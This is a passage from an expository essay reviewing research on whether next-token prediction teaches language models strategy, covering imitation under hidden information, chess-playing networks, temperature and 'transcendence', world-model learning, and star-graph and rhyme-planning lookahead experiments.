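The loss has raised the model's probability for machine 3, because an expert's choice is stronger evidence for a machine than one loss is against it. The probability rises to 1/2 after a second loss on that machine and 2/3 after a third. If the model instead treats the choice as its own, the factors 0.6 and 0.1 drop out, and a single loss reduces the probability to 1/13. Ortega and colleagues simulated three runs of twenty rounds with each method. The model that took its own choices as evidence settled on a wrong machine in two of its three runs, and in one of them it chose machine 3 nineteen times and won five times. The model that discounted its own choices was mostly choosing the best machine by the end of every run.

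The same thing could happen in bargaining. Suppose that experienced art dealers refuse an offer of 60 only when they have heard privately that the buyer is keen, and that nine in ten keen buyers then pay 100. The transcripts don't mention what the dealers heard, so a model trained on them will predict an income of 90 from refusing. If it then refuses an ordinary buyer, who pays 100 with probability 0.4, the true expected income is 40, less than the 60 it turned down. The model has learned to sound like a strong negotiator, but it lacks the information that made the dealers' refusals a good choice.

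Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be small if the observations reveal most of what the expert knew, and large if they are ambiguous. Douglas and colleagues give the example of a model that is unsure who wrote a paper. It guesses a name, then treats that name as if an informed person had written it, and continues with more confidence.

Douglas and colleagues add a second problem, which arises even if nothing about the world is hidden. In their example, a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win. A heart in the first round wins with probability 1/2, whatever follows, and every other sequence loses. The best plan is to play three diamonds. Suppose a model learns from players who choose at random and is then asked for the first card of a winning game, as Shlomi suggested for chess. A random player who starts with a diamond wins only a quarter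 of the time, because the next two cards must also be diamonds. Two thirds of winning games therefore start with a heart, so the model chooses a heart first with probability 2/3.

The model's prediction about the random players is right, but it underestimates how well the model itself would do. After a first diamond, the model would always play the other two diamonds, because every winning game that starts with a diamond continues that way. It avoids the better opening because the players in its data would have wasted it. Douglas and colleagues call this predictor-policy incoherence. It should make a predictor too cautious about any plan that requires several good moves in a row, which is a serious weakness in a strategist.

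The remedy is to let the model play, keep the games that it wins, and train it on those. In the card game this can be followed by hand:

| Rounds of retraining | Probability of a first diamond | Probability of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| 3 | 4/5 | 9/10 |

Each round doubles the odds of the better opening, and Douglas and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, repeated retraining of this kind leads to an optimal policy. But the retraining selects games by their results, as STaR does, so it is a form of outcome training. The proof therefore supports the view that models trained to predict text need rewards to learn reliable strategy, at least when the training data come mostly from weak players.

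They also tried the remedy on small networks. One learned noughts and crosses from all 255,168 possible games, then played against an opponent who moved at random. With a win counted as 1 and a draw as 0.5, it scored 0.57 when it moved first and simply continued the game. When the researchers asked it for a winning game, it scored 0.71, and two rounds of training on its own games raised this to 0.83. We can infer little from this improvement about strategy against people, because a random opponent doesn't respond to the network's moves.

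### What a predictor can learn by watching experiments

Despite these results, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) show in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* that a model can sometimes learn to act by watching. They trained a network to imitate an expert in a system of five variables, A to E, some of which affected others. The links differed between episodes. The expert first changed each variable in turn to see what it affected, then used what it found to make one of them as large as possible. D never affected E in the training episodes, but in the test episodes the strongest influence on E ran through D.

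The network carried out the experiments, discovered the new link and earned close to the maximum reward. Its choices matched the expert's more closely than those of any of four simpler rules, such as repeating the action that had produced the highest value. In a harder version with ten variables, it also limited its experiments to the five that a cue marked as relevant, even when it had never seen that combination of five.

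This is compatible with what Ortega and colleagues found, because their expert knew something that the record left out, whereas the record here shows the expert finding out what it needed. A predictor can copy a method of finding things out, and the method will work in a new situation as long as the predictor is allowed to use it. By this reasoning, a transcript in which a negotiator asks questions before making an offer would be better training material than one in which the negotiator already knows the answers.

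Lampinen and colleagues also tested DeepMind's Chinchilla, a base model with 70 billion parameters. The model was given objects that differed in colour, shape and texture. It had to alter objects to find out which one of these features mattered, then pick the object that was unique in that feature. The relevant feature was always one of the same two in the prompt's four worked examples, and the test used the third. Chinchilla could do this if the examples included explanations and written reasoning, and failed without them.

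This success by a model trained only on prediction counts somewhat against Yudkowsky's doubt. The model applied a procedure for investigating causes to a case that the examples didn't cover. But the researchers had selected examples that worked well for the two familiar features, they used only three prompts in each condition, and the number of possible experiments was small. The objects also didn't respond to the model as an opponent would. Lampinen and colleagues expect models with some active training to develop more robust strategies than purely passive ones. Their results fit Christiano's suggestion that a predictor's useful reasoning comes from copying reasoning that people have written down.

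### Whether strategy requires a goal

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, raised a more basic objection in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, and that predicting the next token isn't a goal because the prediction changes nothing in the world, including which token comes next. Without a goal, he argued, no action is right or wrong, so a system has no standard for correcting itself. In his view, a language model learns what a person would say in a situation, but not what would happen as a result.

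Patel replied that imitation can supply a starting point from which a system then learns by experience. Sutton disagreed because he thought that prior knowledge has to be knowledge of something, and that only a goal gives it a standard of truth. A small experiment by Douglas and colleagues supports Patel. Their model had to open a padlock with fifteen switches. Ten digits of the code were the same in every game, and the other five changed. The model first learned from experts who knew the code. After further training on its own attempts, with failures marked, it opened about 17% of the locks. A model that had learned only from random attempts opened 0.05%. Nearly all of that advantage came from imitation, since the first model already opened 16% before the further training. The feedback mostly improved its prediction of whether the lock would open, so Sutton's objection still holds in part.

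*Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* answers a broader version of the objection by arguing that calling an AI a next-token predictor confuses two levels of description. In the essay's view, people also predict the next piece of sensory data at the level where the label fits an AI, and AIs do more than predict at the level where people do. This is a good reply to anyone who infers what a system can do from the name of its objective. It is less effective against Sutton, because a person's predictions serve actions that have consequences, while a base model's outputs had no consequences during training.

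Researchers also disagree about whether having a goal is a definite property. Some attribute goals to a system whenever doing so helps predict its behaviour, while others look for internal states that correspond to goals. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) concludes that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. Strategic competence doesn't depend on the answer, because an experimenter can supply a goal in the instructions and see whether the model's choices serve it. Similarly, a hired negotiator can get a client a good price without caring about the client's business.

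### How a predictor could come to pursue goals

A language model could come to behave as if it had a goal in at least five ways. The most common is imitation, in which the model continues the words of someone pursuing a goal. Another is to give the model a result and ask for the actions that led to it, as in the card game. Both methods require only prediction, so they share its problems with hidden information and with weak players in the data.

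The goal may also come from a program around the model. The program prompts the model to predict the consequences of many possible actions, then carries out the action with the best predicted result. Because the program makes the choice, the combination can plan even if the model can't, so its performance shouldn't be credited to the model alone.

A more speculative possibility is that goal-directed computation develops inside the network because it improves prediction. A model has limited capacity to allocate between computing the next token and keeping information for later ones. If it allocated that capacity by predicting the effects, rather than by fixed rules, its loss might fall, and training would favour the change. The ability might then appear in tasks other than prediction. Experiments on lookahead can test whether ordinary next-token training produces any computation about later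 tokens.

Outcome training is the most direct way to teach a model strategy. It can strengthen behaviours the model learned by imitation or create new ones. But rewarding results doesn't guarantee that the model will have a long-term aim. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, uses the word "motivation" for a pattern in a model that favours actions predicted to lead to a certain result, which can be as trivial as closing a bracket. A model may win games because of many such narrow patterns, and lose when the game changes enough that they no longer produce good play.

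A predictor could also write a dangerous plan without pursuing any goal. A plan's effects depend on its contents and on who follows it, so a model that continues a document entitled "How the attack succeeded" could do as much harm as one that had the attack as its goal. Yudkowsky made a similar point in a 2021 discussion with Ngo, saying that every output of an AI affects the world, even if people describe the task as intellectual. Ngo thought that a system trained only to understand the world and answer questions would be fairly safe to question. That may be true of what the system would do unprompted, but a user could still ask it for a plan and carry it out.

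A strategic plan has to be good as well as convincing, and learning to predict text does not directly teach a model the difference. Most written plans don't come with a record of their results, so a model lowers its loss on them by matching what planners write, whether or not the plan would have worked. Histories, court records and annotated games do describe what happened afterwards, and a model could learn from them which plans tend to fail. Game records are the most complete because they include every move and the result.

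## Models trained only on game records

To test prediction by itself, researchers train a small network from scratch to continue written records of games, then let it play. The training doesn't reward winning, and the network never reads an explanation of the game. Most of this work uses chess, because the website Lichess publishes billions of games and chess programs can measure how well a network plays. The usual measure is an Elo rating, which is calculated from game results. A player rated 200 points above an opponent can expect to score about 76%, with a draw counted as half a win. Ratings from different websites and programs aren't directly comparable.

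Networks trained only on game records play competent chess, and some play better than anyone whose games they learned from. They are still much weaker than networks of similar size that learn from a program's search for winning moves.

### A board inside the network

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two networks, of 25 and 50 million parameters, on 16 million Lichess games. Each game was a string such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", in which "1.e4" means White began by moving a pawn to e4. The networks predicted one character at a time and had no access to a board or the rules.

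The larger network made legal moves 99.8% of the time. It scored 64% against the weakest setting of Stockfish, rated about 1300, and the smaller network scored 46%. In a random sample of 100 games, every game had departed from the training data by the tenth turn, so the networks weren't repeating games they had been trained on.

Simpler predictors have difficulty producing only legal moves. *Predicting Human Chess Moves* (2025) uses models that consider at most four preceding tokens, and warns that they can return illegal moves because they have no information about the state of the game. *The Chess Transformer* (2020) trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on chess games and obtained plausible moves. But according to *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025), that model lost every game against Stockfish's weakest setting by repeatedly making illegal moves.

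Karvonen suspected that his networks kept track of the pieces, and tested this with linear probes. A linear probe predicts what is on a given square from a weighted sum of a network's activations, the numbers the network computes while processing a game. The probe does very little computation itself, so if it is accurate, the network has probably already computed what is on the square. On new games, the best probes identified the contents of 99.6% of squares. Probes of a network with random parameters reached 74.7%, partly because at least half of a chessboard is always empty.

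A probe might find information that the network never uses, so Karvonen also edited the activations. He chose a piece that the network was about to move and erased it from the internal board by subtracting the probe's weights for that piece, leaving the written game unchanged. If the network relies on its internal board, its next moves should be legal on a board without that piece. About 41% of moves were legal on that board before the edit, and 92% were legal after it in the larger network. The edit also blurred the positions of other pieces, but the result is good evidence that the network uses its internal board to choose moves.

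Kenneth Li and colleagues had earlier found an internal board in a network trained on Othello, a simpler board game. That network learned from random legal games, and the same methods worked poorly on a network trained on about 133,000 human games. Karvonen's result shows that a network can also form an internal board from human games if there are enough of them. Human games matter for strategy because random games show which moves are legal but provide no good play to copy.

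### Playing at the level the record implies

The argument about simulated authors implies that a predictor should continue a weak player's game with weak moves. Karvonen's networks behaved this way. A probe on a trained network could tell players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% on one with random parameters. The training data didn't include ratings, but estimating a player's skill helps predict the next move.

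He then averaged the activations over 2,000 games by strong players and subtracted the average over 2,000 games by weak ones. The difference is a direction that stands for skill, which he could add to the network's activations or subtract from them. The larger network played 5,000 games against Stockfish's weakest setting in each condition:

| Starting position | No change | Skill added | Skill subtracted |
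|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

The probe classified 99.4% of games with random openings as games between weak players. The network therefore seems to have played badly from those positions partly because it was predicting the moves of weak players. Adding the skill direction raised its score by a factor of 2.6.

The gain was much smaller in games from the standard starting position. Karvonen suggests that the network had little room to improve there, because the average rating in its training games, 1690, was already above its own level. The skill direction recovered an ability that the network wasn't using but didn't make its best play much stronger.

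### Outplaying every player in the data

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model trained to predict chess moves can play better than every player it learned from. They trained three networks, each with 50 million parameters, on Lichess games from January to October 2023, capping the players' ratings at 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. The training text contained each game's moves and result, but not the players' ratings or the rules of chess.

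The researchers rated each network by having it play 100 games against each of three levels of Stockfish. They had rated those levels at about 1550, 1840 and 2140 by playing them against other programs on Lichess. A network lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts. The researchers repeated this at several temperatures, from 0.001, at which a network nearly always plays its most probable move, to 1.5.

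At a temperature of 0.001, the networks capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. The network capped at 1000 was therefore rated roughly 500 points above the best players in its data, enough to expect a score of more than 90% against them. The network capped at 1500 didn't surpass the best players in its data. At a temperature of 1, none of the three networks did, and a short proof explains why.

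Suppose that $k$ players produced the records, and that each was equally likely to face any given position $x$. Let $f_i(y \mid x)$ be the probability that player $i$ makes the move $y$. A predictor with unlimited data gets the lowest loss by matching the average of the players:

$$\hat f(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y \mid x)$$

Now give every move a value, and let $R(f)$ be the average value of the moves that $f$ makes. $R$ is linear in the probabilities, so the value of an average of players is the average of their values:

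$$R(\hat f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \le \max_i R(f_i)$$

A perfect predictor that samples from its own predictions in effect picks one of the recorded players at random for each move. The quality of its play is therefore an average over those players, which can't be higher than that of the best one.

Lowering the temperature breaks this link. With temperature $\tau$, the software raises each probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

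$$P_\tau(y) = \frac{p(y)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_{y'} p(y')^{1/\tau}}$$

A temperature of 1 leaves the model's move probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures shift probability towards the most likely move, whose probability approaches 1 as the temperature $\tau$ approaches zero. Zhang and colleagues prove that if always choosing the most likely move outperforms the best player, then so does sampling at any low enough temperature. Always choosing that move amounts to taking a vote among the players, which can produce better play than any one of them.

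For example, suppose that each of three players finds the good move in some position with probability 0.4, and otherwise makes a blunder that neither of the others makes. The predictor gives the good move a probability of 0.4 and each of the three blunders 0.2. At a temperature of 0.5, it squares these numbers, and the good move gets

$$\frac{0.4^2}{0.4^2 + 3 \times 0.2^2} = \frac{0.16}{0.28} \approx 0.57$$

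If all three players make the same blunder instead, that blunder has a probability of 0.6, and a lower temperature makes the predictor worse.

| Temperature | Good move, three different blunders | Good move, one shared blunder |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 31% |
| 0.25 | 84% | 16% |
| Top choice only | 100% | 0% |

In both columns each player is equally good and the predictor is perfect. Whether it outplays them depends on whether their mistakes differ.

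### How much of the improvement is voting

To check this explanation, Zhang and colleagues took 100 games that the network capped at 1000 had played at the lowest temperature. They compared each of its moves with 100 alternatives sampled at a temperature of 1, using Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each. The lower temperature improved that chance by only 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. Moves played at the lower temperature also matched Stockfish's first choice 29.6% of the time, compared with 22.6% at a temperature of 1. This fits the idea that weak players mostly play reasonable moves but blunder at critical moments, each in a different way.

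They explain the failure of the network capped at 1500 in the same terms. A player rated 1000 may resemble a player rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but the difference between players rated 1500 and 2000 is more than random mistakes. Consistent with this, moves in positions that occurred more than 100 times were less varied in the data with higher caps. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence covers only three caps and common positions, which come mostly from openings and endgames.

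Voting can't be the whole explanation. After about move 15, almost every position is new, so a network usually has no earlier players' moves to count. It has to estimate what players would do from similar positions. This generalisation is closer to strategic competence than voting is, and the proof assumes it. Zhang and colleagues describe their result as "just denoising of errors" rather than evidence of new abstract reasoning.

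### Mistakes that most people share

Players who learn from the same books may well make the same mistakes. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied when a predictor can outdo its sources despite such shared mistakes. They trained language models on paragraphs about fictional people and places, written by simulated experts who each got many of the facts wrong.

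A vote worked well when the experts' errors were independent. With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts, a model that always gave its most likely answer was right more than 80% of the time.

A model can overcome shared errors if people write more about what they know. Suppose one chess player always finds the right move in one kind of endgame and two others always make the same blunder. If all three reach such endgames equally often, a model trained on their games assigns the blunder a probability of 2/3, so its top choice is wrong. If the specialist reaches them three times as often as each of the others, the good move has a probability of 3/5 and the top choice is right. If different players specialize in different positions, the model can play better overall than any of them. In the experiment, models became almost perfectly accurate even when each expert knew as little as 1%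 of the facts, provided there were enough experts and they kept mostly to their own subjects.

A predictor can also combine what different people know. On questions that required two facts no single expert had, a model answered 34% correctly, compared with 20% for a simple shortcut. It answered over 60% correctly when it wrote out the intermediate step. Abreu and colleagues leave open whether a predictor can discover a skill that none of its sources had even in part.

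These experiments concern facts rather than moves, but the same reasoning applies to strategy. A model trained on records of negotiations could average out individual negotiators' mistakes. If most negotiators make the same mistake, the model will learn it, and a low temperature will cause the model to make it more consistently. Skilled negotiators' records would correct the mistake only if they made up most of the records of situations where it occurs.

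### More games and better players

Badanin (2026), in *CHSM8*, trained a much larger network, of 210 million parameters, on 1.07 billion Lichess games between players rated at least 1800. A separate program ruled out illegal moves, and the network always played the most probable move that remained. Over 999 games against Stockfish set to a strength of 2000, it earned a rating of 1837. Stockfish's rating scale differs from Lichess's, so this result doesn't show that the network outplayed the players whose games it was trained on.

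The network reached a rating of about 1700 in the first 5% of training, and the remaining 95%, on games by the same kind of player, added fewer than 150 points. Further training on 26 million games that each included a player rated at least 2200 raised its rating to 1890.

Badanin also tested whether a network trained on a champion's games would play like the champion, a question disputed earlier in the case of Magnus Carlsen. He trained 14 copies of the network, each on the games of one player, including Bobby Fischer and Garry Kasparov. Thirteen became better at predicting their player's moves, but all 14 stayed within about 40 points of the original network's rating of 1890. The copy trained on Hikaru Nakamura's games adapted the most to its player, and its rating fell to 1850. It seems a network can learn a champion's habits without the ability to calculate that makes them work. However,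 there were only a few thousand games per player, so a larger sample might help.

The size of the network is not the main obstacle. Badanin cites a network of 270 million parameters that reached a Lichess rating of 2895 in fast games after training on Stockfish's evaluations of moves. The rating scales differ, but hardly by enough to explain a gap of about 1,000 points. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026) reports that a language model's rating rose from 1782 to 2697 after seven rounds of training on the results of a search. Both models learned from a program that searches for winning moves, so neither result shows how well a model can play by learning to predict human games.

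### Chess play by general language models

Large base models would be more informative, since they learn from prose as well as game records, but the available evidence on how well they play is weak. Fauber (2024), in *Learning the Latent Rules of a Game from Data*, gave ten language models 1,000 chess positions and asked each for a move. Eight were base models of up to 7.1 billion parameters, and two had been trained to follow instructions. None produced a single legal move.

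The form of the question may explain much of this. Fauber listed the pieces and their squares, as in "h1:K, a2:P". This format is rare in ordinary text, where chess games usually appear as lists of moves. His prompt was also an instruction, which suits post-trained models better. The zeros show that these models couldn't do the task as given, but they may have learned more about chess than the task revealed, as Karvonen's network had.

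GPT-3.5-Turbo did far better. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* cites a 2023 analysis by Mathieu Acher that estimated its rating at about 1750. But OpenAI had post-trained this model, so the rating can't be credited to prediction alone.

Badanin's network, trained only on chess moves, played a 200-game match against ChessGPT-base, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters trained to predict chess games, books and forum posts. Badanin's network scored 87%, though it was one-thirteenth the size. Training on writing about chess evidently didn't make up for ChessGPT-base's other disadvantages, but the two models differed in too many ways for the match to show whether that writing helped at all.

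### Learning what actions do

A network could learn how a game works without learning to play it well, and a separate program could then do the planning. In *From Next Token Prediction to (STRIPS) World Models*, Núñez-Molina, Gómez and Geffner (2025) tested this with STRIPS, a formal language that describes each action by what must be true beforehand and what the action makes true or false. For example, to stack block A on block B, a robot must be holding A, and B must be free, with nothing on top of it. Afterwards, A is on B, the robot's hand is empty and B is no longer free.

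Núñez-Molina and colleagues trained networks on sequences of actions without describing the states in between. The networks had to learn which actions were possible at each point, which the researchers treat as equivalent to predicting the next token. However, these sequences were easier to learn from than ordinary text. They included impossible actions labelled as impossible, which people seldom write down at every step, and extra tokens that described how each sequence began and ended.

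After training, the researchers used the network to determine which facts held after each action and worked out the rules from its outputs. They counted a fact as a requirement for an action if it was true before at least 95% of the action's occurrences. They then gave the rules to an ordinary planning program, along with starting positions and goals that hadn't appeared in training. With rules from their best general-purpose network, the planner solved every test problem in block stacking, ferry transport, sliding-tile puzzles and parcel delivery, and 98% of problems in a large maze.

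That network used a special form of attention, the mechanism by which a network draws on earlier tokens. Standard networks did nearly as well in training, but on longer sequences they judged every action correctly in only 24% to 58% of cases. Yet the rules that researchers extracted from them using short sequences were just as useful to the planner, so a network can contain accurate rules and still fail to apply them over many steps.

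The training sequences were random, so the records don't show anyone pursuing a goal. The networks learned what each action does, and the planner supplied the goal and the search, so the networks contributed knowledge rather than strategy. These problems also have no opponent. In a game, a planner would need to predict the other side's reply as well as know the rules.

### How far chess resembles other strategy

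Chess is a game of strategy in Schelling's sense, since the result of a move depends on the reply. A network can't win at chess through persuasive language, so the chess results are good evidence that next-token prediction alone can produce some strategic competence.

But chess is unusually favourable to a predictor. Both players see the whole board, so the records don't omit the kind of private information that misled the predictor in the example of the prize and the frog. The players' aims are also known and directly opposed, so neither can gain by compromising or making a promise. A strong move doesn't usually depend on what the opponent believes, whereas the right choice in the painting sale depends on what a particular buyer will pay.

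Chess records also differ from prose in that almost every token is part of a choice. Prose about negotiations or wars describes only a few of the choices, often long afterwards, and its writers sometimes have a reason to misrepresent them. Training a network also takes many records. Karvonen used 16 million games, which would take a person playing ten a day more than 4,000 years to play. Few other kinds of strategic contest have left so many complete records.

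A rating also does not show how a network finds its moves. The network could work out the opponent's reply before choosing a move, or recognise the kind of move good players make in similar positions. Both methods could produce the same score against Stockfish, but recognition is more likely to fail when the position is unlike anything in the training data.

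## Whether next-token training teaches lookahead

Researchers test whether next-token training teaches lookahead by training networks on puzzles that can't be solved by recognising familiar positions, and by searching inside trained language models for computation about later words. Both kinds of work suggest that prediction alone teaches some lookahead within a forward pass, usually over a short distance. The puzzle experiments also show that the choice of training examples matters a great deal.

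### A puzzle with one difficult step

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, designed a puzzle on a star graph, which is a set of numbered points (nodes) arranged in branches that all leave the same starting node. For example, a graph with three branches from node 7 might look like this:

- 7 → 12 → 30 → 4
- 7 → 25 → 9 → 18
- 7 → 3 → 41 → 16

The model gets the nine links, such as "9 18", "7 3" and "30 4", in random order, followed by the start, 7, and a target, 18. It has to write the path 7, 25, 9, 18.

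Only the first step is difficult. Three links leave node 7, and nothing about nodes 12, 25 and 3 indicates which of them leads to the target. The numbers are random and change from graph to graph, so memorizing numbers from earlier graphs doesn't help. But the only link into 18 comes from 9, and the only link into 9 comes from 25, which is next to the start. A solver that traces the path backwards never has to choose between branches. It could also follow each branch forward to its end, but either way it has to find the path before it writes the first step.

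Next-token training makes this harder to learn. During training, the model predicts each token from the correct tokens before it, even where it would have written something else, a method called teacher forcing. When the model learns to predict the 9 in the answer, its input already includes "7, 25", so it only has to find the link that begins with 25 and copy the other end. It can find 18 the same way. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.

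Once the model has learned the shortcut, its errors on the first step are the only training signal left for learning to trace backwards. Getting that step right takes a chain of lookups, all of which must be correct. If the network could learn any of ten operations at each stage, there would be 1,000 possible chains of three operations and 100,000 chains of five, and a chain with one mistake would do no better than a guess. Bachmann and Nagarajan prove that, under certain assumptions, the time needed to learn the task from the first step alone grows exponentially with the number of operations. This is a concrete case of Yudkowsky's worry about abilities that reduce the loss only once all their parts are in place.

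Three kinds of network were trained on up to 200,000 graphs: a small transformer (the usual design for language models), Mamba (a different design), and GPT-2 Large, which had already learned from ordinary text. All of them eventually fitted the training graphs. On new graphs of exactly the same shape, they found the path about as often as random guessing among the branches would, which is one time in five for a graph with five branches.

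Two further tests support the explanation. When the researchers supplied a random first step, the models nearly always followed that branch to its end, whether or not it led to the target. When the researchers trained models to write the path backwards from the target, even small networks learned the task. The networks could therefore learn the necessary lookups, but ordinary training on the forward path didn't teach them to do so.

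This objection differs from the more familiar one that a language model's small errors accumulate. A model with a 1% chance of error on each token has about an 87% chance of making at least one error in 200 tokens, but a program that checks the model's work might correct its errors. In the star graph, the model guesses its first step, so a checking program could only make it try one branch after another.

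Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that the same problem affects ordinary text. A novelist may choose a backstory because it will resolve a conflict, yet describe the conflict first. A model can learn to write a resolution that fits the earlier chapters without learning how the author set it up. They didn't test this, but if they are right, it would matter for models trained on records of negotiations. A buyer may open low to leave room for a concession. A model that sees the opening offer during training can learn to predict the concession without learning how to choose an opening offer.

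### Learning from easier versions

Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, disputes both the diagnosis and the conjecture. He confirms that small language models fail the original task, even when trained on a continuous supply of new graphs with only nine nodes. But several minor changes make the task learnable with ordinary next-token training.

One change that helps is to sometimes ask the model for the path to a node partway along the branch. In the graph above, this could be the path to 9 instead of 18, which is one step shorter. Once the model has learned the shorter problem, it can extend the solution to the longer one. Mixing graphs of different lengths also helps, as does training on branching trees and testing on star graphs. Frydenlund argues that each change divides the task into smaller parts that the model can learn separately.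 Some of these changes help even though the Clever Hans shortcut is still available, so the shortcut alone can't explain the failure.

He also argues that the difficulty isn't really planning. In one experiment, models had to start by listing the first and last nodes of each branch as a pair, which requires following links but not choosing between branches. Only 4 of 80 training runs produced a model that solved the task. The models could usually identify the first and last nodes but couldn't pair them correctly.

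This shows that the models lacked a component of planning rather than the ability to compare finished plans. That component still matters for strategy, because a player who can't work out where a forced sequence of moves ends will choose badly even if they would recognise the best ending. Frydenlund's results undermine the broader claim that next-token prediction can't teach such a task at all, but none of his methods kept working as he added more branches or made them much longer. He also cautions against treating graph puzzles as a substitute for search problems in natural data.

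In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov et al. (2024) had more success by controlling the mix of easy and hard problems. They trained small networks on 883 million problems in which the network had to name the next node on a path through a graph of up to 41 nodes. Randomly generated graphs rarely required looking more than one or two steps ahead, and a network trained on them did poorly at five steps, even though its training had included some problems of that depth. When the researchers made every depth up to 20 equally common and removed clues that would allow guessing, the network became almost perfect. Another network, trained on depths up to 12, could also solve problems of depth 13 and 14, but none deeper.

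They also worked out how the successful network did it. For every node at once, the network stored a set of other nodes reachable from it, and each layer combined these sets. If the set for node 1 included node 3, and the set for node 3 included node 5, a layer could add node 5 to the set for node 1. The distance these sets cover can therefore double at each layer. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) describes a network built on the same principle, in which five doublings would extend a one-step check to 32 steps. So a network needs few layers to look far ahead, if training finds the right parameters.

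Two features of the experiment limit what it can show about language models. Each position in the network could use information from later positions, whereas an ordinary language model can use only earlier ones. Frydenlund found that being restricted to earlier positions accounts for part of the difficulty of star graphs, though he reports that Saparov and colleagues also succeeded on more general graphs with networks restricted in this way. Larger graphs were also harder to learn, and adding parameters didn't solve the problem.

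### The depth ceiling

Text doesn't contain equal numbers of problems at every depth, so it matters what a model can learn without that help. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) trained each model on star graphs of a single depth. They define depth as the number of nodes on each branch after the start, so the graph drawn above has a depth of three. The models had to give only the first node on the correct branch, which removes the teacher-forcing shortcut because there are no later tokens to predict.

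The training was still next-token prediction, with no reward for the model's own answers. But the model got no help with the intermediate steps, and a partly correct method did no better than guessing.

| Model and method | Greatest depth above chance |
|---|---|
| Small transformer, trained from scratch | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 3 |
| GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned | 5 |
| Best fine-tuned models, tested on deeper graphs than they trained on | 8 |
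| GPT-5.4, no examples in the prompt | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, examples in the prompt | 7 |
| Models trained to write out the steps | 20, the greatest depth tried |

The small transformer had eight layers and 1.6 million parameters. Adding layers or widening it didn't raise its limit. Its success on graphs of depth three revises the earlier report of complete failure, but is compatible with Frydenlund's results, since his smallest graphs had depth four. Its failure at depth four, with no shortcut available, is further evidence that the shortcut isn't the only obstacle.

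Xu and colleagues distinguish discovering a strategy from executing it. A model discovers the backward method if training leads it to parameters that carry the method out, and executes it by applying those parameters to a new graph. Models trained directly on graphs of depth six, seven or eight never did better than guessing, but models that had learned from graphs of depth five could solve some of depth eight. The models therefore had enough capacity to go beyond five steps, but direct training on the harder graphs didn't lead them to the method. This also explains why Saparov and colleagues saw much deeper lookahead, which Xu and colleagues put at 15 steps or more. A model that has learned a three-step search needs only one more repetition to solve a four-step problem.

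Fine-tuned models were also limited in how far they could trace a branch. When they failed on graphs deeper than those they had trained on, they often stopped too soon on the right branch. In the graph above, this would mean answering 9 instead of 25. Such answers made up 95% of Qwen2.5-7B's errors in one comparison.

Xu and colleagues used a lenient standard for the depths in the table, counting a model as capable at a given depth if it did detectably better than chance for at least one number of branches. With two branches, guessing gives 50%, so a score of 55% would count if the test had enough graphs. A depth of seven for GPT-5.4 therefore doesn't mean it reliably plans seven steps ahead. The fine-tuned models often scored nearly perfectly at one depth and only at chance at the next.

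The small transformer gives the most direct evidence about what next-token prediction teaches by itself. GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B had already been through post-training when Xu and colleagues fine-tuned them, and nobody outside OpenAI could fine-tune GPT-5.4. The researchers switched off GPT-5.4's hidden reasoning so that it had to answer in a single forward pass. The limit they found in GPT-5.4 remained after a great deal of other training, and later models may exceed it.

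Writing out the backward path removes most of the difficulty. Models trained to do this solved graphs of depth 20 after 20 training updates, because each written node turned the next step into a lookup. Human text contains many worked solutions that could teach a predictor this way, although people leave out steps that seem obvious to them.

It is hard to say whether ordinary text is more like the balanced mixture or the single-depth training. Ordinary text includes problems of many depths, which should help a model build up from easy ones. But if problems that need deep lookahead are rare, a model may never learn to solve them, like the network trained on random graphs. For many strategic choices, three steps would be enough, such as an offer, the likely reply and what to do next. A negotiation is harder in another way, because the other side usually has several possible replies, whereas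 each node on a branch has only one successor.

### Planning a rhyme

The graph experiments show what networks can learn from artificial data. To study lookahead in models trained on ordinary text, researchers often use rhyming couplets. A poet writing the second line can choose its last word early and build the line around it, or start writing and look for a rhyme at the end.

*What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 study in which Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Before the model began the second line, its activations already included a pattern that represented "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed this pattern, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead. They could also make the line end with a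 word that didn't rhyme, such as "green", by inserting a pattern for that word.

The change from "was like a" to "was a" came before the rhyme, which is evidence that the model had already selected the last word and chosen earlier words to suit it. But Claude 3.5 Haiku is a post-trained model, so the result doesn't show that prediction alone taught it to do this. Maar and colleagues also point out that the evidence was a few examples from a closed model, so other researchers can't reproduce it.

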